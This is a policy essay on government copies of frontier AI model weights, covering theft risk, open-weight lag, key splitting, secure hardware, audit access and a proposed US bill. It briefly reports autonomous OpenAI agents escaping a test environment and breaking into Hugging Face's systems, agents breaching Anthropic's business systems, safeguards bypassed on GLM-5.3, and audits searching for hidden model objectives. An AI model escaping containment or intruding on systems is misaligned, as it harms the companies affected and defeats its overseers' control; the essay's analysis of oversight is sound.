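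Two incidents at the largest US developers became public in October 2026. Prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in a company conference room. Officials said the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) dates the discovery to around 30 September. A microphone could record a research idea or a spoken password, but not the trillion numbers that make up a model's weights. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had accessed its weights, and the engineer pleaded not guilty.

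The other incident involved Cathedral, a security start-up whose AI agents broke into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software. eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) that the agents took less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said no weights, source code or conversations were exposed. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk.

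Both incidents suggest that weights are harder to reach than a company's offices and business software. They are weak evidence that d is low, because, as far as anyone has reported, neither was an attempt by a state to steal weights. In the Anthropic case, a supplier created a way in, and an agency that used the same software might have had the same weakness.

### Would a classified facility be safer?

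Supporters of government copies can reply that a classified facility may guard weights better than a company does. RAND's security levels give this argument some support, because SL5 requires protection equivalent to the US rules for top secret intelligence, which some agencies already follow. RAND also thought that standard products and practices could not feasibly defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A developer has to connect its model to the internet to serve the public, whereas an agency can run its copy on an isolated network.

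It is therefore plausible that g is lower than d for the best-protected facilities, but much less plausible that this is true of every agency that might want a copy. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. It also warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. A civilian agency in such a country might have its copy stolen by its own government's spies.

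A low g still adds to the total, however. With d at 10%, even an excellent vault with a 1% risk raises the chance of theft to 10.9%. The government could offset this by helping the developer improve its own security. To keep the total at 10%, such help would have to reduce d to:

- about 9.1% if g is 1%
- about 5.3% if g is 5%

The developer would therefore need only modest help with security if the government's vault were well guarded, but enough to halve its own risk of theft if the vault were mediocre.

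If the agency would otherwise run the model in a commercial data centre set aside for government customers, putting the weights on a classified cluster replaces a copy instead of adding one. The move reduces the total risk of theft if the cluster is safer than the data centre.

### How a stolen copy loses value

A thief who steals the best model has an advantage only until an equally capable one is free to download. Several researchers have measured how far downloadable models, called open-weight models, lag behind closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private.

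*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures general ability with an index compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight release, it finds when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows daily until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. The research group Epoch AI uses its own index of general ability.

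The lag seems to be longer for cyberattacks, which are one of the main reasons to worry about theft. Epoch AI's Barry compared the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested two older Chinese models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these attacks had 32 steps, and the institute estimated that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

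| Source | Ability measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | General | Average of 4 months since January 2026 |
| AISI | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Barry | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |

A simple model turns these lags into a thief's advantage. If L is the lag in days and a is the model's age in days since its release, the thief's advantage lasts L − a days, or not at all if a is larger than L. Using round figures of 90 days for general ability and 200 for cyberattacks gives:

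| When the thief gets the weights | Advantage in general ability | Advantage in cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before release | 120 days | 230 days |
| On the day of release | 90 days | 200 days |
| 90 days after release | None | 110 days |
| One year after release | None | None |

This makes early government access riskier than later access. The US framework of 2026 lets agencies see a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners do. If agencies receive a copy of the weights, a thief could get them while the model is most valuable. Raschka also notes that developers may reach a given score privately well before they release a model that does, so a thief who took an unfinished or unreleased model could have an even longer lead.

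The loss of value also reduces the risk from a copy that an agency stores for a long time. Suppose the 5% risk of theft is spread evenly over the year after release. The chance that a thief gains any advantage in general ability is then 5% × 90 ÷ 365, or about 1.2%. The chance of gaining an advantage in cyberattacks is about 2.7%. Traffic limits also become more useful, because the thief who needs 93 days to send the file would finish with a model roughly as capable as one that anyone could download.

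These figures may understate the advantage. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, even unintentionally, so the private results may be a better guide to what a thief would gain.

A thief can also do a lot of damage with a lead of a few months. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, to trusted defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Five months after announcing Mythos, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 also had strong cyberattack abilities, and that simple techniques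 got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. A thief who had stolen Mythos at the start could have searched for the same flaws before the defenders had fixed them. A thief who stole it five months later would have gained much less, because attackers could already download a model with similar abilities and weak safeguards.

The loss of value also depends on somebody continuing to publish powerful models. If the leading Chinese developers stopped, or a government banned such releases, a stolen copy could keep its advantage for years.

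The government's copy becomes outdated as quickly as a stolen one. Keeping it current by replacing it every three months would mean four deliveries a year, each putting a new, valuable model in the vault.

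## What objections remain if the government's copy is never stolen?

If a government kept its copy of a model's weights perfectly secure, most of the cryptographers' argument would not apply, because that argument concerns what thieves, spies and corrupt insiders could do with exceptional access. Monteiro thinks opponents of exceptional access have relied on security arguments for so long that they have little to say against any scheme that is secure.

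Opponents of encryption backdoors had a tactical reason to argue from security. Officials had the advantage when they presented the dispute as privacy against security, because the bodies that decide such disputes give security great weight and much of the evidence is secret. Susan Landau and others answered that government access would also make people less secure. That argument fails once somebody designs a safe enough scheme. Nobody has done so for encrypted phones or messages, but guarding a file in a vault is a much easier problem, so opponents of government copies of model weights are more likely to need another argument.

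### Three tests of the security argument

Monteiro uses three cases to test whether security can explain everything that critics of exceptional access believe.

Suppose Congress required phone makers to adopt Stefan Savage's unlocking scheme, but also let police search phones only when investigating serious crimes. US law restricts telephone wiretaps to a list of offences, but sets no such limit on phone searches. The unlocking feature would add risk, while the new limits would remove some by reducing the number of searches. If the two effects balanced, anyone who judged the package by security alone would have no reason to object. However, the limits would not reduce the risk from a thief who stole the manufacturer's key. Monteiro accepts that some of the risk exists however rarely the police use the feature.

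The same trade is easier to make with weights, because the government can cancel out the risk of theft from its vault by helping to improve the developer's security. Someone who objected only to theft would then have to accept the copy, whatever the government planned to do with it.

Many critics of exceptional access prefer government hacking, in which police break into suspects' devices through existing flaws. Monteiro points out that hacking tools leak too. In 2017 somebody took 900 gigabytes of data from Cellebrite, a company that sells phone-unlocking tools. More than 2,000 US agencies have acquired such tools, and their spending rewards companies for keeping flaws secret, which leaves those flaws unfixed in everyone's phones. Two senior GCHQ officials made a similar criticism in 2018, writing that hacking was "completely at odds" with demands for governments to disclose every flaw they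 find, according to The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*.

A law that banned police from buying these tools and required Savage's scheme instead might therefore make phones safer overall. Judged by security alone, it would then expand the right to privacy, even though it would give police a way into every phone. Monteiro does not claim that phones would be safer overall, and doubts that anyone could calculate this, but argues that the calculation should not decide the matter by itself.

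Hosted access to AI models raises the same difficulty. An agency could use a hosted model to sort through citizens' messages, even though hosting creates no extra copy to steal. People who would object to this as strongly as if the agency ran its own copy are objecting to the use, and better security would not satisfy them.

In August 2021 Apple announced that its devices would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud. Once a user had about 30 matches, Apple's servers would run a second check, and then a person would review the images. Other companies already scanned every photo on their servers, but Apple would have learned nothing about the photos of users below the threshold. Apple published favourable reviews from three cryptographers, one of whom said he knew of no approach that preserved privacy better.

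*Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), several of whose authors had signed the 1997 and 2015 reports, criticized Apple's scanning plan. It described security flaws, such as doctored images that fooled the matching software, but according to Monteiro it never claimed that the plan was less secure than scanning on servers. Its most basic objection was to scanning everyone's private data "all the time, without warrant or suspicion", which would apply even if the software never made a mistake. Apple shelved the plan in 2022.

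This case is the closest of the three to a state's use of AI. Even if a model that screened every citizen's phone records never leaked anything, the objection to searching people without suspicion would still apply.

### Who may run the copy, and who would know?

Monteiro does not say what a fuller idea of privacy would contain. Privacy is also only part of the objection to a secure government copy, since the weights hold nobody's messages. Monteiro quotes the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway, who called encryption "a tool for shifting power", and that phrase fits the objection better. A copy of the weights also shifts power, because it lets a state use the model without the developer's agreement.

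Protecting the copy from theft leaves open the question of who may run the model. In the vault case, any three of five officials can recover the key. This keeps out a thief, but if all five work for the same agency, its director can order them to open the vault.

Protecting the government's copy from theft does not limit what the government can use it for. Clipper's escrow agents were to release a key for one chip, under one legal authority, until a set date. Model weights have no such limits built in. The model at Los Alamos helps to study plutonium, but an agency could use the same file to analyse intercepted calls.

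The developer would probably not find out about a new use, because it cannot see inside a classified network unless the agency shows it.

| | Escrowed key | Hosted access | Running copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state gets | Other people's messages and files | The model's answers | The model's answers and the model itself |
| Who outside the agency can refuse | The escrow agent, if it is independent | The developer | Nobody, unless a law or contract gives someone that power |
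| Who outside the agency can keep records | The escrow agent | The developer | Nobody, unless the agency shares its logs |
| Can the state alter the model? | Does not apply | Only as far as the developer allows | Yes |

### From reading to acting

An escrowed key lets a state read. Some schemes would also let it forge messages, but otherwise the key only reveals what people have already written. A copy of the weights lets a state act. The two formulas show the difference:

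Decryption: m = D(k, c)

Running a model: y = f(w, x)

A government that decrypts a message gets only what the sender wrote, but a government that runs a model chooses what to request, which might be a cyberattack, a military plan or ten thousand persuasive letters. It could also train the model further to remove its refusals, or train it on classified files to make it better at a job the developer forbids.

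A model also changes what a state can do with messages it has already collected. Suppose an agency holds the messages of a million people who each write 1,000 words a day:

1 million × 1,000 = 1 billion words a day

An analyst who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so reading everything would take more than 8,000 analysts. At RAND's upper estimate of half a cent per 750 words, a model would cost:

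1 billion ÷ 750 × $0.005 ≈ $6,700 a day

*Bugs in Our Pockets* raised a related worry that Apple's plan would have made surveillance easy, whereas democratic societies make searches difficult. A shortage of analysts has limited surveillance in practice, and a state could use its copy of a model to remove that limit without changing any law.

Refusing to give governments copies of model weights would not stop them from using AI to sort people's messages for surveillance. A state can download an open-weight model and run it without permission, and sorting messages probably does not require the latest model. Laws on collecting and searching data therefore matter more for this surveillance than who holds the weights. A copy of a leading closed model gives a government more of an advantage in work where being a few months ahead matters, such as cyberattacks.

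### Britain's secret order to Apple

The public would need to know that a government holds a copy before debating how officials use it. Britain's dispute with Apple shows how long a government can refuse to confirm even a widely reported demand.

British law lets the home secretary give a company a "technical capability notice", an order to maintain the ability to help investigators. Companies may not reveal that they have received one, even to a legislature, according to FIPR's *explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025). Apple received a notice in January 2025, according to the campaign group EFF (2025), and the *Washington Post* reported it on 7 February.

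The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to most iCloud data on users' own devices, so Apple cannot read that data. The order reportedly covered users worldwide. Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain on 21 February, the Law Society of Ireland's *Apple pulls end-to-end encryption in Britain* reported that day. Apple said that it had "never built a backdoor or master key" and never would. But according to Martin's *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (2026), the withdrawal appears to amount to compliance, because Apple can read the accounts of customers without the feature.

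Apple challenged the order in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases. The judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) recounts what followed. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025. That August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The *Financial Times* then reported a second order, issued in September, which covered only British users, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new ‘backdoor’ order over Apple encryption*. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first case because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought another in July 2026.

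On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. Crane (2026) explains in *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* that the government had failed to show that confirmation would damage national security. The judges inferred that the government had already authorised briefings to journalists, and said anyone with even a passing interest in the subject already knew about the notice.

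The contents of the notice are still secret. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a hearing on that question in the first half of 2027. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), new users in Britain still could not turn on the feature as of 21 November. Existing users will eventually have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, but Apple had set no deadline.

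The secrecy also extended to legislators. Two members of the US Congress told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the vice-president and the attorney general but forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress. In the British Parliament, the security minister declined to answer a question about the order.

A secret demand for weights could be even harder to discover. Apple had to withdraw a feature, which its customers could see, but a developer could hand over a copy of its weights without changing its product. Without a leak, the public might never learn of it.

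### Limits in Australian and European law

Australia passed its own access law, the Assistance and Access Act, in December 2018. Officials can ask a company for voluntary help, order it to use an ability it already has, or order it to build a new one. They cannot order it to build a "systemic weakness" into its encryption. The government must publish how many requests and orders the police issue each year, but anyone who reveals a particular order without permission can face up to five years in prison. As a result, Australians usually cannot learn which companies are affected.

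A copy of weights in a vault would not break the ban on systemic weaknesses, which is a security rule, because the copy weakens nobody's encryption. It would not conflict with the best-known European ruling either, for the same reason. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights relied on the danger to all users when it rejected Russia's decryption requirement. Monteiro quotes a commentator who thinks the ruling leaves room for a method that would not weaken everyone's security.

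Other parts of European human rights law could still restrict how a state uses a model on people's data. Monteiro observes that Europe's highest courts emphasised procedural safeguards in earlier surveillance cases. Those safeguards would be more relevant to a government copy than the reasoning in *Podchasov*.

The European Union's plans are less settled. In early 2026, some critics of its draft law on child abuse images feared that other provisions could bring back the scanning requirement it had dropped.

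The EU already has a published law on official access to AI models, the AI Act, which lets its AI Office demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to help. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts this with the US executive order of June 2026, which relies on a classified threshold. The article argues that government access can be legitimate, and objects mainly to criteria that outsiders cannot see. Published criteria would give courts and legislators a standard for judging an agency's conduct, though they would not make a copy any harder to steal.

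### Does one government's access lead others to demand theirs?

Australia's law somewhat supports the cryptographers' forecast that demands for access would spread. Its strongest order is called a "technical capability notice", a name Britain had already used in a 2016 law. But Britain and Russia made their own demands without a US law to copy.

Governments have also begun to compete for early access to AI models. In September 2026 *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. An official explained the request by saying "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Washington wanted to make sure US systems were secure first. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute.

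The administration soon changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October that developers could again give Britain early access. The dispute was about who could test the models first, and neither government was reported to be seeking a copy of the weights, so the dispute is only indirect evidence about how demands for copies might spread.

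Copies of one model may spread less widely than access to encrypted phones would, because the developer's home government can restrict who gets them. Any country where Apple sells phones can threaten its business there, but a country that demanded an American developer's weights might also have to overcome US export controls. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic barred every foreign national from using two of its models, including the company's own foreign employees. A government that restricts even the use of a model is unlikely to let a foreign agency take the weights.

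Countries that cannot get a copy may look for a model of their own. RUSI describes a group of companies planning Britain's first "fully sovereign" frontier model, an EU package to support European AI, and a Singaporean national programme that builds on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. These projects would give more governments a model that no foreign company or state could switch off or monitor, without adding another copy of an American developer's secret weights.

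### The case for leaving the decision to elected governments

After the tribunal's ruling, a British government spokesperson said that decisions about public safety belong with "democratically elected governments and independent judges, not in the boardrooms of technology companies". The spokesperson compared access to online data with a judge's power to authorise a search of a suspect's home, parcel or car.

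The objection that a copy gives a state too much power has a serious reply. If officials have to ask a developer before they use a model for defence, the company decides what the country may do. Voters cannot remove the company's directors, who can change its policy whenever they like. A legislature can specify which agencies may run the model, require a warrant before they use it on citizens' data, and punish officials who break the rules.

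The comparison with a search warrant fits reading people's messages better than it fits using a model to act, though. A judge who authorises a search knows whose home the police will enter and why. A model may answer thousands of requests a day, and no single request might show that an agency has begun to screen a million people. To limit that kind of use, a legislature would have to define the permitted purposes in advance and give somebody outside the agency the power to inspect its records. The limits also have to bind later governments, which will inherit the copy.

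The argument from democracy is weaker when the government hides its copy from the legislature. Lawmakers cannot restrict the use of a copy they do not know exists, and the agency that holds it cannot claim to have their approval.

The Apple case shows that courts can help but can be slow. The tribunal twice rejected the government's claims to secrecy, but about 21 months passed between the first press report and official confirmation, and there is still no ruling on whether the notice is lawful. According to Martin, the tribunal also noted that the government can settle or withdraw from a case to avoid confirming a secret. If a dispute about weights took that long, an agency might have replaced the model several times by the end, and anyone could probably download one as capable as the original.

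## Could a government get what it needs without an unprotected copy?

A government can reduce the risks of theft and misuse by taking only the access to a model that its purpose requires. Most purposes do not require readable weights on a government computer.

| Purpose | Least access that serves it | What the government gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | Hosted access or inspection at the developer's site | Testing without the developer's cooperation |
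| Continuity | Encrypted dormant copy | Immediate use |
| Classified use | Running copy on state machines, or in sealed hardware once it exists | With sealed hardware, the freedom to alter the model |
| Stopping a dangerous model | A legal power to give the developer orders | Nothing, since a copy does not help |
| Running a model in an emergency | Encrypted dormant copy, with machines and trained staff ready | Some hours or days |

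### What testers lose without the weights

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides testers' access into three levels. With black-box access, testers can only send requests and read the answers. These tests reveal more if the developer turns off its outer safeguards and supplies a version of the model without trained refusals. Even then, testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible requests, and the tests have proved unreliable at finding hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

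Grey-box access also gives testers a partial view of the model's internal calculations and lets them fine-tune the model on their own data. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that do not appear in ordinary use, so it gives a better estimate of what a thief could do with the weights. White-box access lets testers see and change all the internal calculations.

The weights can stay on the developer's servers at all three levels, because testers can work through a special interface or at the developer's office. An interface can still leak some information. Researchers have worked out details of a model's architecture from the word probabilities it returns.

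How much testers gain from deeper access depends on what they are looking for. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an experiment in which two teams searched a model for a hidden objective. The team with the weights and training data found it, and the team with only an ordinary interface did not. In the paper's own tests, access to a model's internal layers was decisive for detecting when a developer had reported a false answer. More queries and computing power helped more in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. Both tests used small models, so the results may not hold for the largest ones.

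What an inspection at the developer's site can find depends on its terms. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that they had six days and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. A copy of the weights would have avoided some of these limits, but so would a law that set better terms. At present, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders' access is at the developer's discretion.

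An agency may also want a copy because its test questions are secret, for instance if they concern biological weapons. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes another solution, tried by Britain's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute), Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The three groups put the model and the questions in a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer that runs only software both sides have approved. This hid the weights from the institute and the questions from Anthropic. The test took under two hours, but it used public questions and GPT-2, an old public model. Doing the same with the largest models would take significant engineering work.

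### A copy that no one can open alone

For continuity, the state needs a copy that it can open if the developer fails, and that is useless to a thief until then. One design works like this:

1. The developer generates a random 256-bit key and encrypts the weights with it, along with the code to run them.
2. An agency stores the encrypted file offline.
3. The developer splits the key into three shares, gives one to a court and one to the agency, keeps the third, and destroys the whole key.
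4. If the developer collapses, the agency asks the court for its share. Any two shares are enough to recover the key and decrypt the file.

The usual method of splitting the key relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point does not. Suppose the key is the number 7. The developer picks a random slope, say 9, and calculates three points on the line y = 7 + 9x, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23:

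| Holder | x | Share: (7 + 9x) mod 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 | 16 |
| Court | 2 | 2 |
| Agency | 3 | 11 |

The key is the height of the line at x = 0. The court and the agency can find it together:

Slope: 11 − 2 = 9

Key: 2 − (2 × 9) = −16, and −16 mod 23 = 7

A thief who steals only the developer's share, 16, learns nothing about the key. The key could be 7 with a slope of 9, 0 with a slope of 16, or 1 with a slope of 15. Each of the 23 possible keys fits exactly one slope, and all slopes are equally likely. A real system replaces 23 with a prime number larger than 2^256.

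Clipper, by contrast, needed the components from both of its agents. The number of shares required is a compromise between secrecy and availability. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of losing its share to a thief and a 90% chance of being available when needed, all independently:

| Shares required | Chance that a thief can recover the key | Chance that enough holders are available |
|---|---|---|
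| Any 1 of 3 | 14.3% | 99.9% |
| Any 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 97.2% |
| All 3 | 0.01% | 72.9% |

The thief also needs the encrypted file. If the agency keeps its share in the same building, one break-in could provide both, and the thief would need only one more share:

5% × (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.5%

That is still a tenth of the 5% risk for an unencrypted copy in the same building.

Any two holders can open the file, so the agency and the developer could open it without the court. A legislature that wanted a judge to approve every use could require the court's share, but then a fire at the court could leave the state unable to open the file.

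### Key escrow for a few keys

This design turns the custody of weights back into key escrow, because the keys now need protection. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes an encrypted file format for model weights. A thief can't use the file without the key, but the paper assumes that a trusted service guards the keys and leaves the protection of that service out of scope.

Insiders are again a risk, because a key share is far easier to steal than the weights. Whoever combines two shares also briefly has the whole key. Threshold decryption can avoid that, because each holder does part of the decryption and nobody assembles the key. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) describes a version in which every holder must take part, so one absence would block access. Threshold decryption would also still produce a readable copy of the weights.

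Coercion is harder to prevent. The court and the agency belong to the same state, so a government that controls its judges controls two of the three shares. It could also secretly order the developer to hand over its share, much as Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to iCloud data. Giving a share to a body in another country would help, but that country could then block access in a crisis.

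However, the scale is far smaller than the cryptographers feared in 1997. A country might have a dozen such keys, one for each important model, and use none of them for years.

*Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) notes that encrypting a stored model prevents theft of its contents but not attacks that make it unavailable. To guard against such attacks, the agency can keep a second encrypted copy elsewhere. This adds little risk, since a thief would need the key to read either copy.

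The agency also cannot tell by inspecting an encrypted file whether it contains a working model. Officials could watch the developer load and encrypt the model, then record a digital fingerprint of the file so they can later check that it has not changed.

### Why protection weakens when the model runs

Splitting the key no longer protects the weights once a computer has decrypted them to run the model. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it, but current systems that apply it to AI mostly use it to hide the user's question. In *Cerium* (2025), one such system for large models, the server holds the weights unencrypted.

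Confidential computing, which encrypts data outside the chips, offers partial protection. It also lets a developer check a machine remotely, through a process called attestation. When the machine starts, its hardware produces a signed statement of the software it has loaded. The developer can check this statement and release the decryption key only to approved software. In their July 2026 research agenda, Gekker and colleagues say this could let developers run secret weights on a customer's machines while keeping control of the weights.

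Confidential computing leaves the weights readable in the accelerator's memory, and it has other limits. Gekker and colleagues warn that even the best systems rely on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. They also say confidential computing was not built to withstand sustained attacks by the most capable states. This is a particular problem for a government copy, because the customer may be an intelligence agency with the machine in its own building. Confidential computing could therefore stop a dishonest technician, but probably not an agency determined to extract the weights.

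Gekker and colleagues propose a stronger device, the secure weight module. It would hold the weights and do all the calculations inside a sealed case, and would erase its secrets if somebody tried to open it. It would accept only a few kinds of request and have no operating system for an intruder to take over. If the module only answered questions, it would also stop an agency from retraining the model to remove its refusals, something no protection against outside thieves can prevent.

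Nobody has built such a module. Leading firms estimate that making hardware resistant to tampering by states will take 18 months to four years, and Gekker and colleagues think the complete module is probably several years away. They also warn that somebody has to generate and hold its keys. In today's confidential computing, the hardware maker usually does this, which adds another keyholder.

Even with a perfect module, an attacker who collected enough of the model's answers could train another model to imitate it, a method known as distillation. The module also would not prevent an agency from using the model for surveillance, unless the developer or a law restricted the requests the module accepted.

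### Logs, waiting periods and expiry

Some safeguards from the encryption designs would work better for a dormant copy of weights than for messages, because the copy would rarely be opened. The court could publish an entry each time it released its share, as ARLEAS would require for each warrant, and an entry every few years would attract attention. But the log would record only that the file was opened, not what the agency then did with the model. The developer and the agency could also combine their shares without telling the court. To oversee a running copy, an outside inspector would need access to the agency's own records of use.

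A waiting period, like the one in Savage's phone design, would give the developer and the judge time to challenge a request. If the court waited 72 hours before releasing its share, people would have three days to notice a forged order. The delay would be inconvenient in a real emergency, but if emergencies were exempt, a dishonest official could claim one to avoid the wait.

Expiry works well for hosted access. Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts that shut off automatically, and Shah and colleagues say developers should give their own staff access to weights only for as long as they need it. Expiry is harder to enforce on a running copy of the model, because whoever controls the machine can change its clock or remove the date check.

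Threshold sharing can make an encrypted copy expire. The developer and the court can destroy their shares without the agency's consent, and the agency can't open the file with its single share. For example, they could agree to do this 18 months after a model's release, when anyone can probably download an equally capable model. This works only if nobody has already recovered the key or secretly copied a share.

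Proof of deletion has the same weakness. Inspectors can watch an agency shred its drives, and a sealed module could produce a signed record that it had erased its contents, but neither would prove that no other copy existed. An agency can give convincing evidence of deletion only if it never had the weights in readable form, or had them only inside hardware it could not copy from.

### The FRONTIER Act's private inspectors

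The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the government information about models without giving it the weights. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The strictest rules would apply to developers that have more than $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Each would have to hire a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the company was doing enough to prevent catastrophes, such as an incident that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. The verifier could see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems.

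The developer could impose security rules on the verifier if those rules were "narrowly tailored" to protect its secrets. For a separate annual audit, which would also cover somewhat smaller developers, the bill explicitly allows companies to restrict note-taking and copying and to require auditors to work on company premises.

Under the bill, the verifier would report to the department at least every six months and have to describe any important limits on its access. Officials would then at least learn of limits like those the OpenAI investigators faced. They could also order an extra assessment and ask for the evidence behind a report. S. 2938, the Senate bill, would instead let the Energy Department request the weights themselves.

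The government would not need a copy of a model to stop it. The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. A company that disobeyed could face fines of up to $10 million a day.

The plan has weaknesses. Developers would choose and pay their verifiers, although the bill calls for rules on conflicts of interest. The verifiers would also bring more people close to the weights. The bill would do little about government copies that already exist. Developers would have to report a theft of weights within 72 hours, but an agency that lost its own copy would not have to report it. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so verifiers would not have to assess how agencies use a model.

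The bill had not become law by the autumn. In August, a Democratic House member was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new rules on containing models after the Hugging Face incident (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

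Outside assessors could also work with the executive order of June 2026, under which the NSA's director both helps to set the threshold and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres check these assessments. The centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from developers, but each would need its own copy of the weights if it ran the models there.

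### Access in an emergency

The main objection to all these arrangements is that a state may need a model when the developer can't or won't provide it. The developer might go bankrupt, lose its data centres in an attack or refuse a military request. Hosted access would then fail just when the state needed it. An emergency order would not help either, because it can stop a model but cannot keep one running.

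The encrypted copy answers part of this objection, because the court and the agency can open it without the developer. Decryption would not take long. At one gigabyte a second, a two-terabyte file takes about 33 minutes:

2 trillion bytes ÷ 1 billion bytes per second = 2,000 seconds

Finding the judge, fetching the drives and getting the model running on unfamiliar machines would probably take much longer. An agency could reduce that time by rehearsing the whole procedure with a published model, which would put no secret weights at risk.

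A published model could also serve as the backup, since an agency can keep one running without worrying about theft. That would be good enough for much government work, but less so for defence against cyberattacks, where published models lag further behind. Many of the strongest published models are also Chinese, which some agencies may not accept.

The objection is strongest when hours matter, as they might during a cyberattack on a power grid. An agency that responds to such attacks has a good case for a running copy of a leading model, already installed and tested, even though the copy adds to the risk of theft. Few agencies do this work, and giving every department a running copy for the same reason would multiply that risk.
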